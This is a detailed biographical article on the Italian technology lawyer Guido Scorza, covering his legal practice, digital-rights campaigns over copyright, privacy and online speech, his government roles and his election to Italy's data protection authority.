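# Guido Scorza: technology lawyer, digital-rights advocate and member of Italy's data protection authority

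## Legal training, law practice and teaching, 1996 to 2020

Guido Scorza is an Italian lawyer who has worked on software, internet and privacy law since the late 1990s. He practised in Rome, taught at several universities and campaigned for digital rights, partly through the Institute for Innovation Policy, an association he co-founded in 2009. From 2016 he handled regulation for the Digital Transformation Team, a unit in the Prime Minister's office whose job was to modernise the state's digital services. In July 2020 Parliament elected him to the four-member board of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. He resigned in January 2026, while the whole board was under criminal investigation. He denies any wrongdoing. The news agency Radiocor reported in *Privacy* that his seat was still empty on 2 July 2026, when the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, urged Parliament to fill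 it.

The Garante (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali) is an independent authority that Italy set up in 1997. It hears complaints, opens its own investigations, and can order a company or public body to stop using personal data or to erase it. It can also impose fines. Garante Privacy's *Geolocalizzazione dei lavoratori, il Garante sanziona Sicuritalia* announces a fine of more than 2 million euros against a security company over the tracking of its workers' location. The four board members make such decisions jointly. The authority's work in a single year included aggressive telemarketing, health data, age checks, deepfakes and the use of artificial intelligence in schools, according to Radio Radicale's *Presentazione della relazione dell'Autorità Garante per la protezione dei dati personali 2025* (2026).

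Most of what the Garante enforces today comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has applied since May 2018. It governs the "processing" of personal data, meaning practically anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it. The organisation needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a contract. It must tell people what it is doing, and it may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most of his time in practice, though, Scorza worked with the GDPR's predecessors, an EU directive of 1995 and Italy's Data Protection Code of 2003, which had many of the same principles but much weaker penalties.

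### Training

In the late 1990s, Italian technology lawyers dealt mostly with software. They handled contracts for supplying and maintaining computer systems, disputes over copied programs and, soon, the first online shops. A legislative decree had given software an established place in copyright law only in 1992. *Il bene oggetto del contratto*, a textbook chapter on the subject, discusses court decisions from before the decree separately and also covers the special public register of computer programs at SIAE, Italy's society of authors and publishers.

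Scorza chose between law and engineering at the very last minute, according to *Guido Scorza*, the profile he wrote for the Digital Transformation Team. He took his law degree at LUISS, a private university in Rome, in November 1996, with a thesis on the legal protection of software. He then earned a doctorate in legal informatics and computer law at the University of Bologna, though its date is uncertain. He gives 2001 in the July 2020 curriculum vitae that Corriere delle Comunicazioni carries as *Guido Scorza*, and 1997 to 1999 in another from the same month. The earlier dates may be the years of study and the later one the year of the award.

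His early work mostly dealt with current legal issues in the technology market. He spoke on software protection at a seminar in the court of Cassino in 1997. By 2000 he was writing about a bill on domain names and about internet advertising, and in 2001 he wrote about the sticker that SIAE required on recordings and the related criminal penalties. The exception is a 1998 note on a bankruptcy judgment, about whether the assignment of future claims binds a bankrupt's creditors. Over the next decade he also wrote about consumer contracts, electronic signatures and open-source software in public offices. His CV has 67 numbered entries for work of this kind, nearly all from before 2010.

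### Practice and teaching

From 1997 to 2011 Scorza worked at the law firm Studio Mazzetti Rossi. In 2011 he and a few colleagues founded E-Lex, a Rome firm that specialises in new technologies, privacy and intellectual property. By 2020 he was a *cassazionista*, a lawyer with the right to plead before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases. He stayed a partner when he went to work for the government in 2016. He writes in his profile that he asked his partners to be patient, and that he might have to keep out of cases connected with the Team's activities. He left E-Lex only when he joined the Garante's board.

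In July 2020 he listed board seats outside the firm at Soundreef, a company that collects music royalties in competition with SIAE, and Altroconsumo, a consumer association. He also listed data protection work for companies and a place on the advisory committee of Binario F, Facebook's training centre for digital skills in Rome. A specialist of his standing could be expected to have such ties, though a consumer association and a social network want different things from privacy law. The ties matter because within weeks he moved from advising companies on data protection to a board with the power to fine them.

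Scorza taught alongside his law practice almost from the start. He has taught the module on computer contracts in Bologna's master's course in legal informatics since the academic year 2001/2, as a *professore a contratto*, an outside lecturer hired for a particular course. He knew the subject from his practice, and he also wrote the chapters on it in a code of computer law (2000) and a handbook (2002), both edited by Enrico Pattaro. For a time he taught computer crime at the Carabinieri's officer school.

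Scorza later began teaching privacy as well, taking on a module about privacy in electronic communications in 2016/17 as part of a master's course at Roma Tre, a public university in Rome. He also co-edited a commentary on the GDPR with Giovanni Maria Riccio and Ernesto Belisario. He kept teaching after he became a regulator. GARR's *Guido Scorza*, a speaker's biography from 2023, lists him as still teaching computer contracts at Bologna, along with the privacy module and a legal clinic on privacy at Roma Tre.

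### Access to source code

Two pieces from the middle of this period show how he argued as a legal scholar. He wrote the first, on what a software company must tell its competitors, with Giovanni Sartor, a leading Italian scholar of law and computing.

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into object code, the instructions a machine runs, and companies commonly sell only the object code. Anyone building a program that works with an existing one needs to know how the existing one exchanges data. If its maker will not explain, one remaining option is decompilation, which means working backwards from the object code to something a person can follow. Decompilation involves copying and translating a protected work, so copyright law would normally forbid it.

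Article 64-quater of Italy's copyright statute allows a lawful user to decompile a program without the owner's permission, but only where this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it. The information must not be readily available, and the user may decompile only the parts needed for that purpose. No one may use the results to write a near-copy. A competitor who decompiles a program does so at its own expense, and the owner does not have to do anything to help.

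On 24 March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position in two ways. One was refusing to give competitors "interoperability information" and let them use it, according to a later summary by the EU's General Court (Tribunale dell'Unione europea, 2012). The refusal affected rival servers for office networks, which handle log-ins, files and printing. Nearly every office ran Windows on its desktop computers, so a rival's server that communicated badly with Windows would lose customers to Microsoft's own server, however good it was otherwise.

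In *L'accesso al codice sorgente* (2006), Sartor and Scorza compare the Commission's case with Article 64-quater and argue that the case reflects a different approach. Under the copyright exception, competitors may decompile software without permission, but they must find out what they need themselves. Under the Commission's approach, the copyright holder must also give them sufficient information. The conflict is between the owner's exclusive right and the competitor's freedom to enter the market, with the spread of knowledge as a third interest (the subtitle refers to freedom, knowledge and competition).

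I think this duty is narrower than the paper's title might suggest, since the Commission wanted specifications of the interfaces, not the source code. The duty also comes from competition law and applies only to dominant companies. A small software house can still disclose nothing, leaving its rivals to rely on Article 64-quater.

Other Italian scholars had criticised the Commission's decision itself within months, in *The European Commission's Case Against Microsoft* (Pardolesi and Renda, 2004). The usual objection to forced disclosure, which Microsoft also made, is that a company has less reason to invest in research if it must share the results with its competitors. The EU court was not persuaded and upheld the decision in September 2007, a year after Sartor and Scorza's paper came out, so the duty they had identified survived. In 2012 the General Court confirmed most of a further fine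 against Microsoft for charging too much for the information, leaving the penalty at 860 million euros.

### Copyright against privacy

The second piece, from 2007, is about a harder conflict, because both sides could appeal to a fundamental right. It grew out of the Peppermint case, which began when a German record label, Peppermint Jam Records, searched for Italians sharing its songs over peer-to-peer networks. In such a network, users' computers exchange files directly, without a central server that a court could shut down.

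Peppermint hired a Swiss company, Logistep. Logistep's software monitored file-sharing networks such as eDonkey for particular titles and stored the IP addresses of users who downloaded them or made them available (Arena, 2008, *Monitoring the Activities of P2P Users Runs Foul of Privacy Legislation*). An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. Normally only the user's internet provider can match it to a name, so Peppermint asked the civil court in Rome to make the providers do so. In the earliest cases the court agreed.

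The letters went out in April 2007. According to Mondaq's *Peppermint's Case*, there were 3,636, each about a single song and with a draft settlement attached. The settlement was 300 euros in that account, but 330 in Arena's and Scorza's. The letters promised that payment would avert criminal proceedings, which was not quite true, since Italian prosecutors can pursue copyright crimes whether or not the victim has settled.

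The argument was over whether Logistep had been allowed to collect the addresses at all. Hardly anyone disputed that a court could order a provider to disclose names. Scorza commented on two of the Rome court's orders, of 9 February and 14 July 2007, in the journal *Diritto dell'Internet*. Caso worked through the statutes in a companion article, *Il conflitto tra copyright e privacy nelle reti Peer to Peer* (2007), and twice referred readers to Scorza's comments.

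One of those points concerns the rule the record companies relied on, a provision of the Data Protection Code that let a party process personal data without consent in order to assert a right in court. Caso replies that the rule removes only the need for consent, so Logistep would still have had to inform the users, for example. In any case, he argues, the rule did not apply to electronic communications, which had a stricter regime that prohibited hidden monitoring of users. The other point is that under the Code nobody may use unlawfully processed data, so the list of addresses could not support a request for names.

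There were respectable answers to this. An IP address alone does not identify anybody, as Mondaq pointed out, and people who join a file-sharing network normally agree to let other users' programs handle their IP addresses. Caso had already responded to the point about consent, arguing that letting a stranger fetch a file from your computer is not consent to mass surveillance. The first answer seems weak to me because the record companies were collecting the addresses to identify people.

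The Rome court reversed its position and began to dismiss the claims after Adiconsum, a consumer association, and the Garante joined the proceedings. Meanwhile, the Garante ran its own investigation with its Swiss, German and Polish counterparts. On 28 February 2008 it ruled that private companies may not carry out such systematic monitoring, and it made the ruling public in Garante Privacy's *Internet* (2008). Arena reports that the Garante classed Logistep's work as surveillance of communications, which the law forbids private parties to conduct. The Garante also found that the companies had used the data for a purpose unrelated to that of file-sharing networks and had not informed users. It gave the companies until 31 March to erase all the data.

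Scorza set out his own view that year in a talk at a privacy conference, *Una sottile linea rossa attraversa l'Europa* (Scorza, 2008). In the slides, he calls the letters "intimidatory" and describes a new holy war that sacrifices users' fundamental rights in the name of copyright. His legal argument is more measured. He grants that copyright is central to the information society, but sees no reason to rank it above other fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property in one article and personal data in another, and the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property expressly leaves the privacy directives in force. As in the Microsoft paper, he looks for the limit of an exclusive right in a different branch of law.

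Scorza concluded that lawmakers must strike a balance by making rights easier to license, containing piracy and guaranteeing privacy. That rules out Logistep's method but leaves open what a record company may do instead. Caso was more definite, and pointed to proposals that would legalise file sharing and pay artists by other means. Scorza suggested copy protection "with a human face" and some form of protected anonymity, but he phrased this as a question and added that he did not think everyone would agree.

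## Digital-rights advocacy, books and columns

Outside the law journals, Scorza made similar arguments with less restraint in newspaper columns, on his own blog and in public appeals, which he often signed on behalf of the Institute for Innovation Policy. The Institute usually acted with other groups. Stati Generali dell'Innovazione's *Insieme siamo il futuro* lists Scorza as its representative among the founders of a network of innovation groups. In early 2012 the Institute and nine other organisations proposed 27 pages of amendments to a government decree on competition (Agorà Digitale, *Emendamenti al Decreto Legge del 24 gennaio 2012, n. 1*, 2012). Two of the ten were trade associations of internet providers, so the alliance was not purely civic.

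Most of the disputes he joined were about who may order something off the internet, and by what procedure.

### Corrections on blogs

In June 2009 the government announced a confidence vote on a wiretapping bill that by then also covered the web. One clause would have required anyone responsible for a *sito informatico* ("computer site") to publish a correction within 48 hours of a request or face a fine of 15 to 25 million old lire (about 7,700 to 12,900 euros). In *Maxi emendamento che cambierà l'informazione in Rete* (2009), a post on his own site, Scorza called the clause a useless sacrifice of free expression that would restrict many people's rights without helping even a few. He wrote that the government did not know the internet and would fear it as long as it differed from television.

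The bill's wording was part of the problem. VareseNews (2010) named Scorza among the experts who shared the fears about the bill, and noted that the term *sito informatico* could cover forums, Wikipedia and personal Facebook pages as well as blogs. Anyone who felt harmed could request a correction. According to the news site Blitz Quotidiano, a website's owner would have to publish the correction, justified or not, with no chance to reply. On a mailing list of internet scholars, one member proposed writing a correction that fully complied with the law while ridiculing the parties behind it. Scorza suggested the schoolchild's scribble "scemo chi legge" ("whoever reads this is stupid"), with doubts about whether it would comply.

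There was a case for the clause, though. Italy's postwar press law already gave people a right of correction against anything in print, including leaflets, and a false story on a popular website can do as much damage as one in a newspaper. Newspapers had only partly complied with this duty, as Blitz Quotidiano pointed out, and nearly always followed the correction with a rejoinder from the journalist. But a hobby blogger, unlike a newspaper, has no editor on duty every day and could incur a five-figure fine by going away for a long weekend.

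In their own appeal, which EDRi's *Italy* (2010) reported in English, the bloggers demanded a full parliamentary debate and amendments. They largely got what they wanted in 2011. Blitz Quotidiano's *Marcia indietro sul bavaglio anti blog* reported that a committee had adopted a compromise from Roberto Cassinelli, a deputy of the centre-right PdL, which kept the 48-hour duty for registered news outlets but exempted amateur sites. The wiretapping bill never became law.

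The question returned in October 2012 with a Senate bill on defamation. In *Commissione Giustizia Senato*, Scorza (2012) warned the mailing list that a committee had approved something worse, a duty on all websites and search engines to remove any content considered offensive. He had also written in the weekly L'Espresso that the committee had passed the "blog-killer" clause. Fabio Chiusi, a journalist, asked whether the clause covered blogs. Scorza (2012) conceded that it applied only to online news outlets, although what counted as one was still unclear, and asked forgiveness: "Synthesis is the enemy of analysis." He had good reason to worry about vague definitions, but the "blog-killer" label overstated the clause's scope. Blitz Quotidiano reported that a 2013 bill from the centrist party Scelta Civica explicitly named blogs, with fines of 8,000 to 16,000 euros.

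### Copyright enforcement without a judge

Scorza's longest fight was with AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. A decree had recently required AGCOM to write rules for online audiovisual services, and in July 2010 it was consulting on the drafts. Scorza (2010), in *Romani REVOLUTION*, complained that the drafts were well hidden on AGCOM's website and that the internet had become one big television.

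On 6 July 2011, AGCOM approved a draft procedure for removing copyright-infringing material from websites. Two weeks later its president, Calabrò (2011), explained the steps to the Senate in *Audizione del Presidente Corrado Calabrò*. A copyright holder would first ask the site's operator to take the material down. The operator would notify the person who had uploaded it, who could object. A dissatisfied party would then have seven days to turn to AGCOM. AGCOM would hear both sides for ten days, then have another 20 days (35 in complex cases) to order the material removed or restored. Ignoring the order could cost between 10,000 and 258,000 euros. The procedure would stop if either party went to court, and AGCOM's decisions could be appealed to the administrative court of Lazio.

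Scorza had attacked the plan in a column for Wired on 19 June, before the draft was out. De Martin (2011), in *sull'AGCOM*, shared the column's opening with the mailing list. Two AGCOM commissioners had accused the critics of propaganda and a "demagogic binge". Scorza answered that the commissioners were reciting a tired old nursery rhyme, in which Italy urgently needs new rules because piracy, "rampant but never measured", will wipe out thousands of jobs.

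Calabrò cited two industry surveys. In one, 37% of respondents had used pirated films or programmes in 2010, and in the other, 23% of internet users downloaded music illegally. He admitted that people would call the figures partisan, but thought the scale of piracy was clearly considerable. The figures address only half of Scorza's complaint, because surveys of how many people copy cannot show how many sales or jobs are lost.

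Scorza raised a more interesting objection in articles he wrote that July, which Fioretti (2011), in *AGCOM*, summarised for English readers. If a politician said something embarrassing in a television interview and someone posted the clip, the broadcaster's copyright could be used to have it removed, ostensibly to avoid economic damage but really because of the remark. Fioretti adds that much the same thing had just happened to an Italian consumer association, without AGCOM's involvement. If so, the abuse was already possible, and the objection depends on whether AGCOM's procedure would have made it easier. The procedure might even have made it harder, because the uploader would have been notified. Calabrò stressed that until then uploaders had no right of reply when an operator removed something at another party's request.

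The evening before AGCOM approved the draft, opponents held a "Night of the Net" in Rome, which opened with a minute's silence and white gags. The speakers included Scorza, the playwright Dario Fo and the politician Emma Bonino. Blitz Quotidiano counted 15,000 people watching online after half an hour and reported 200,000 protest emails to AGCOM. In a statement carried by Blitz Quotidiano's *La notte della rete contro il bavaglio*, the organisers claimed that AGCOM was about to give itself the power to black out foreign sites and remove content from Italian ones without a judge. Calabrò told the senators that the draft did not allow access to sites to be blocked and that it left the final decision to the courts.

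The protesters seem to have overstated what the draft said about blocking sites, but they had the stronger argument about judges. Leaving the courts open is a real safeguard for a broadcaster with a legal department, but much less of one for a person who would have to pay a lawyer to defend a three-minute clip they posted. The two sides were also closer than the gags suggest. Calabrò blamed piracy partly on the industry, which released films online months late and tied them up in exclusive deals, and Scorza had called for easier licensing in 2008.

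Calabrò had also cited the e-G8 as a sign that governments were at last treating the problem as international. The French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, promoted this internet meeting in Paris before the G8 summit of May 2011, and Scorza attended as a civil-society participant.

AGCOM did not adopt the 2011 draft. In June 2012, when new commissioners were about to take over, Scorza signed a letter for the Open Media Coalition, an alliance that included the Institute and the national journalists' union. The letter, published by VareseNews as *Napolitano non firmi il decreto di nomina dell'Agcom* (2012), asked the President of the Republic not to sign their appointment. The new commissioners took office anyway and on 12 December 2013 adopted a copyright regulation, AGCOM's *Delibera n. 680/13/CONS* (2013). It came into force on 31 March 2014, did not target end users and required a request from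 the copyright holder before AGCOM could act, according to Blitz Quotidiano. AGCOM said it had listened to the consultation and to the European Commission.

Blitz Quotidiano reported that the Commission had sent objections to the draft and that lawyers for consumer associations, led by Altroconsumo, planned to use them in court. In *#ddaonline*, Scorza (2014) told the mailing list in May that Frank La Rue, the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, had discussed the regulation in a new report. He advised people to read the report rather than his own post about it.

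That September the administrative court of Lazio referred the regulation to the Constitutional Court, on appeals by Altroconsumo, internet providers and others. Vita reported this as a defeat for AGCOM in *Agcom bocciata sul copyright online*. But the Constitutional Court sent the case back because the lower court had not adequately explained how the laws it was challenging gave AGCOM such a power. The administrative court then accepted that AGCOM had regulatory tasks in copyright, which could extend to preventing access to particular content online. The critics had lost, though their 2011 warning about blocked access had been roughly right.

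### SIAE's monopoly

Article 180 of the 1941 copyright law gave SIAE, the society whose stickers on recordings Scorza had written about in 2001, a monopoly on acting as intermediary for authors' rights, which includes licensing their works and collecting royalties. The government's decree of January 2012 opened the market for related rights, such as those of performers, but not for copyright. The first amendment that the Institute and its allies proposed would have opened it for copyright too.

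The case for the monopoly was about efficiency. Luca Scordino, a member of SIAE's management board, argued that a single repertoire serves famous and unknown artists better, and that the goal should be to bring repertoires together rather than to liberalise (Note Legali). A bar owner who wants to play music can then get one licence instead of working out which society represents which song. The composers Ennio Morricone and Nicola Piovani defended SIAE in Cinemaitaliano.info's *Giù le mani dal diritto d'autore* by saying that a poem deserves the same protection as a material possession. This seems irrelevant, since the reformers were proposing only to let authors choose who collects their royalties, not to abolish royalties.

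In June 2016 the competition authority called for the system to be liberalised and completely reformed, including SIAE's role. Menegon (2023), writing for a free-market think tank, quotes the authority's opinion and argues that partial liberalisation would achieve little. Italy kept SIAE's monopoly when it implemented an EU directive on the subject. SIAE's rival Soundreef said at the time that 8,000 Italian authors, a tenth of SIAE's members, had already moved to it. Italy later admitted other collecting societies but still excluded for-profit managers.

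In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exclusion was incompatible with EU law. It held that protecting intellectual property could justify some restrictions, but not a general and absolute ban on independent managers from other member states. The decision largely vindicates the Institute's 2012 position. Scorza had a professional interest in the issue, since what he said about SIAE in those years was also the case of his client Soundreef. In its statement on the ruling, Soundreef (2024) thanked E-Lex, which had represented it in its main copyright disputes from the start, with a team that Scorza led at first.

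### The right to be forgotten

In May 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. The page stays online and can still appear in other searches. The search engine has to weigh each request against the public's interest in the information. Google soon received requests about serious criminal records, embarrassing photos, bullying and old allegations.

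Google set up an advisory council to help it decide on principles, and sent it around Europe to hear from experts. The council had eight outside members, including Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales and a former German justice minister. The head of the French data protection authority refused to take part because she thought participation was inappropriate for a regulator with enforcement powers, according to Fortune's *Google hosts meetings across Europe on privacy rights* (2014).

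Scorza, who was not yet a regulator, spoke first at the hearing in Rome on 10 September. He spoke in Italian, and the interpreter's English in the published transcript (Google, 2014) is sometimes garbled, but his argument is clear enough. He began by questioning the general practice of applying old rules to new technology, which may hold up a change before anyone has judged whether it is good or bad for society. He then set the right to be forgotten against a right to history. He said that Herodotus wanted to preserve the deeds of ordinary people as well as heroes, that today's news is the material of tomorrow's historians, and that removing a search result was like tearing pages out of a history book.

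He also rejected two of the proposed tests. He argued that whether the person is a public figure should not matter, because public figures do things of no public interest and unknown people become involved in matters of public interest. He said the age of the news should not matter either, since public interest is governed neither by "a clock nor by a calendar". When a politician returns after a ten-year absence, for example, the old stories matter again. Sylvie Kauffmann, an editor at Le Monde, asked whether links could be hidden for a fixed period, as some archives are. Scorza said no, because public institutions close archives in society's interest, whereas here a private company would be choosing.

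His strongest point was about procedure. Someone whose removal request Google refuses can go to a judge or an authority, but the page's author has no comparable remedy if Google grants it, and may never find out. A company trying to avoid risk will therefore remove results when in doubt. Scorza wanted a judge or an independent authority to decide instead. When La Rue, who sat on the council, asked whether the existing system could become a form of censorship, Scorza agreed completely. The philosopher Luciano Floridi asked whether people should trust a company or a government agency with decisions about the links. Scorza replied that trust was not really the issue, since companies look after their shareholders, whose interests are not always those of authors.

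The history argument is weaker. Delisting affects searches for a name, so a historian looking up an event or a place can still find the page. La Rue's answer was that one could defend almost any restriction on the internet by pointing out that libraries still exist. Peggy Valcke, a law professor on the council, raised a harder case with the next speaker. Anonymous blog posts had falsely reported the death of a Belgian celebrity, and she asked how removing the links would harm free expression. Scorza's test of public facts would not protect a false story, but his preferred procedure would leave it in the results until an authority had ruled.

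In Italy that authority would often be the Garante, so from 2020 Scorza was among those deciding such cases. His last notable appearance as a civil-society advocate was in Brazil in 2015, at the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on how the internet is run.

### Books and columns

Scorza wrote in his profile for the Digital Transformation Team, "In the end I chose to be a journalist," and added that destiny had chosen for him. He is a *pubblicista*, the Italian category for people who write for the press alongside another profession. He wrote for La Repubblica, Il Fatto Quotidiano, L'Espresso and Wired, sometimes as a blogger and sometimes in the news and politics pages. He also taught on a master's course in digital journalism at the Pontifical Lateran University.

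His first books for general readers came out of the campaigns. He wrote *Meglio se taci* ("Better if you keep quiet", 2015), about freedom of speech in Italy, with Alessandro Gilioli, a journalist who had spoken at the Night of the Net. In *Internet, i nostri diritti* ("The internet, our rights", 2016), he and the journalist Anna Masera moved from particular bills to the rights people should have online. *Governare il futuro* ("Governing the future") followed in 2018.

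By 2020 artificial intelligence had become one of his main subjects. He was running a law journal's observatory on algorithms and AI, according to the CV in Corriere delle Comunicazioni. That year he published *Processi al futuro* ("Trials of the future") and a book on AI with Alessandro Longo, a journalist who had covered the AGCOM dispute for La Repubblica. According to its subtitle, the book with Longo is about AI's impact on "our lives, rights and freedoms", a broader subject than privacy law, which applies only where a system uses personal data.

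He kept publishing books as a regulator. Three more almost certainly date from his time on the board: *Neuroverso*, *La privacy degli ultimi* ("The privacy of the least", with Eduardo Meligrana) and an explanation of privacy for young people and their parents, with Michela Massimi. *Diario di un chatbot sentimentale* ("Diary of a sentimental chatbot"), which definitely dates from that time, came out in spring 2025 and covers how chatbots affect people's lives, from ELIZA to current models, according to the description in *Videointerviste* on guidoscorza.it.

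ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, did little more than turn users' sentences back into questions, yet some people confided in it. The attachment was one-sided. One of Scorza's interviews about the book is titled "Illusion of a chatbot friend". The book also discusses what happens when AI "gives voice to the past". This recalls the hearing in Rome, where he defended the historical record against deletion, since AI used in this way can distort that record without deleting anything.

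By 2025 Scorza sounded different on regulation. In 2014 he had warned that old rules could hold back new technology. In 2025 he discussed regulation on the podcast Legal4Tech, including the Garante's action against the AI companies OpenAI and DeepSeek. The episode's description, written by the hosts rather than Scorza, presents regulation as essential for steering technology towards human well-being. Still, the change of emphasis fits his move to the Garante, and the two positions are compatible if the rules he had in mind in 2014 were outdated.

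The site also carried *Garantismi*, a numbered series of short commentaries whose title plays on the Garante's name. Number 127, from spring 2025, is about a British Ministry of Justice experiment with algorithms meant to predict future crimes. Scorza's site files the commentary under "pre-crime" and describes the system as controversial.

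## Government work and election to the Garante's board

Scorza attacked the government's internet bills in the early 2010s, but he also began working for the government in those years. His first post was in the Prime Minister's task force for the digital agenda, from June 2013 to February 2014, according to the CV in Corriere delle Comunicazioni. The digital agenda was Italy's share of an EU programme to move public services online and spread internet access and digital skills. The job probably ended with Enrico Letta's government, which fell that February. Scorza was working for the Prime Minister when AGCOM, which is independent of the government, adopted the copyright regulation he had fought.

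### The Digital Transformation Team

Scorza's second post, with the Digital Transformation Team, lasted longer. The team worked for Diego Piacentini, a senior Amazon executive whom Matteo Renzi's government appointed special commissioner for the digital agenda on 16 September 2016. Its models were the US Digital Service, Britain's Government Digital Service and Estonia's information system authority, according to the activity report by Team per la Trasformazione Digitale (2018). By 2018 the team had 29 experts from outside the civil service, mostly managers and technologists, and a budget of 18 million euros for the year.

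The Team wanted to build an "operating system" for the country, a set of shared components that any public office could use. A town hall that wanted parents to pay for school meals online, for example, would not have to develop its own payment system. Some of these components already existed in law but hardly in practice. A 2012 law had created a single population register to replace the separate ones kept by municipalities, which were all supposed to join by the end of 2014. In October 2016 only one had. By the end of September 2018, 715 had joined, with 9.8 million residents. The public payment platform, pagoPA, handled about 900,000 transactions from its launch in 2014 to the end of 2016, and 8.6 million in the first nine months of 2018. These are the Team's own figures, and 715 is still less than a tenth of Italy's municipalities, but both projects had clearly made little progress before.

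Scorza joined the Team on 31 October 2016 as head of Italian and EU regulatory affairs. One of his CVs gives January 2016, which cannot be right because the government had not yet appointed Piacentini. His profile for the Team gives the October date, a term until the end of 2019 and pay of 75,000 euros a year. That was slightly less than the 80,000 to 200,000 euros Piacentini was offering the technologists he hoped to recruit as "missionaries", according to De Biase (2016) in Il Sole 24 Ore. Scorza remained a partner at E-Lex.

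Paolo Barberis, the Prime Minister's adviser on innovation, had introduced Scorza and Piacentini. Scorza thought Piacentini had probably not been convinced before then that a team full of technologists needed a lawyer. Scorza wrote that they agreed Italy would also have to change how it wrote its rules on innovation.

### Rewriting the Digital Administration Code

The clearest example is a legislative decree of 13 December 2017, which amended the Digital Administration Code, a 2005 law on how public offices use digital documents and communicate with citizens online. Scorza had published a commentary on four of the Code's articles the year it became law. The Team worked on the amendments with the government's Department of Public Administration. It had hired Scorza for this kind of work, but it is unclear how much of the wording was his.

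The Team's main complaint was that the Code prescribed particular technologies, which soon went out of date. For example, some documents had legal effect only if the signer used a "digital signature", which in Italian law is one specific kind of electronic signature. The amended Code instead describes what a signing tool must do, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) decides which tools qualify and updates the list. More generally, the decree replaced the Code's technical rules with guidelines that AgID can revise after a public consultation online. A better way of signing can then become valid without a change to the Code. This fits the warning about old rules that Scorza had given Google's advisory council.

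The disadvantage is that an agency now settles questions the law used to settle, so a lot depends on the agency. This was rather awkward for the Team, which said in its activity report, less than a year after the decree, that AgID as then organised could not carry out the tasks the Code gave it.

Other changes affected citizens more directly. The decree made it simpler to choose a "digital domicile", an electronic address where public offices can send official messages with the legal force of a registered letter. It set up a digital ombudsman at AgID for cases where a public office had ignored someone's rights under the Code. Public offices already had a duty to share their software, and the decree provided a place to publish the source code. Scorza had written about open source in public offices as early as 2003.

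The most important change for privacy was a new Article 50-ter, which established a national data platform. The platform was meant to collect data that public offices held in separate systems, let offices share it and allow analysts to study it with machine learning. Offices would not have to ask citizens again for information they could look up. But keeping some data separate protects people. A patient who gives information to a hospital does not expect the tax authority to see it, and the GDPR restricts such reuse. The Team said it aimed to comply with the GDPR in all its projects and to involve the Garante. Within three years Scorza was on the Garante's board, which had to judge such assurances.

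The Team was sceptical about the law it had helped to rewrite, pointing out that even countries far ahead of Italy had done without a digital administration code. It thought skilled staff, money and penalties mattered more, and it wanted the economy ministry to penalise municipalities that had not joined the population register by the end of 2019. The register's history supports this view. Almost no municipalities joined for years after the law creating it came into force, and progress came after the Team took over its technical direction.

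### Advising the minister and representing Italy abroad

Scorza became legal adviser to Paola Pisano, the minister for innovation in Giuseppe Conte's second government, which was formed in September 2019. Pisano coordinated digital policy across the ministries. A later speaker biography of Scorza lists the advisory post alongside his work for the Team.

The Covid-19 epidemic soon made data protection urgent for the government. Punto Informatico's *74 esperti a supporto della politica sul Covid* (2020) lists Scorza among 74 experts the government called on that spring. He was in the group on the legal aspects of handling data in the emergency, while another group looked at how big data and AI could help politicians make decisions. The two subjects were closely connected, because data on infections or people's movements helps epidemiologists but also reveals a lot about individuals.

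He also had two international roles. One was as Italy's deputy representative on the Governmental Advisory Committee of ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN decides, for example, which endings, such as .com or .wine, domain names may have and on what terms companies may sell names under them. Through the committee, governments advise ICANN's board on public policy, especially where ICANN's decisions touch on national laws or treaties. The board can reject the advice but must give reasons. A major subject after 2018 was the public directory of people who had registered domain names, which was useful to the police and trademark owners but hard to reconcile with the GDPR.

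The other role was in the policy subgroup of the Council of Europe's ad hoc committee on artificial intelligence. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with many more members, set up the committee in 2019 to examine whether AI needed a legal framework based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The committee concluded that it did, and a successor committee negotiated the AI treaty that the Council adopted in 2024. The subgroup was one of several that prepared the first committee's work, so any contribution Scorza made to the treaty was early and indirect.

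### How Parliament elects the board

Under Article 153 of the Data Protection Code, Parliament alone elects the Garante's board. The Chamber of Deputies and the Senate each elect two members for seven years. They use a "limited vote", in which each deputy or senator votes for fewer candidates than there are seats, so the opposition can usually win one of the two seats in each chamber.

The four members then choose a president from among themselves. If they are tied, the oldest becomes president (Manancourt, 2020, *"Data Privacy". Intervista ad Antonello Soro*). The president's vote decides the matter when the board splits two against two.

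Since 2018, candidates for the board have had to apply publicly. The chambers and the Garante must announce the selection on their websites at least 60 days before the election. Candidates must apply at least 30 days before it, and their CVs are published online. They must offer guarantees of independence and have proven experience in data protection, particularly in law or computing. An amendment in Senato della Repubblica's *Atto Senato 1586* (2019), which did not become law, repeated these requirements but would have had the government name the Garante's president, even though the Garante supervises the government's own databases.

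By then, Article 153 still called for experts in law or computing but no longer required the board to include both, as the version quoted by Blitz Quotidiano in 2012 had. In June 2019, shortly before the election was due, 1,700 academics appealed for a board with a mix of skills that included computing, according to a headline in Key4biz's *Archivio Tag*.

### Thirteen months late

Parliament had elected the outgoing board, under Antonello Soro, on 6 June 2012, and its term ran out on 19 June 2019. With no successors ready, the government issued a decree on 7 August that kept the old board in office for ordinary business and urgent matters for at most another 60 days, until 7 October (Camera dei deputati, *Conversione in legge, con modificazioni, del decreto-legge 7 agosto 2019, n. 75*, 2019). A parliamentary committee then voted unanimously to move the limit to 31 December, according to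 the Parlamento italiano.

That month the coalition of the Lega and the Five Star Movement had collapsed, and in September Five Star formed a new one with the Democratic Party. The change upset any understandings the parties had reached about the seats. Key4biz reported chaos in the Senate over whether to reopen applications, and asked in a headline whether the point was to let in "new favourites". New candidates had come forward by the end of October.

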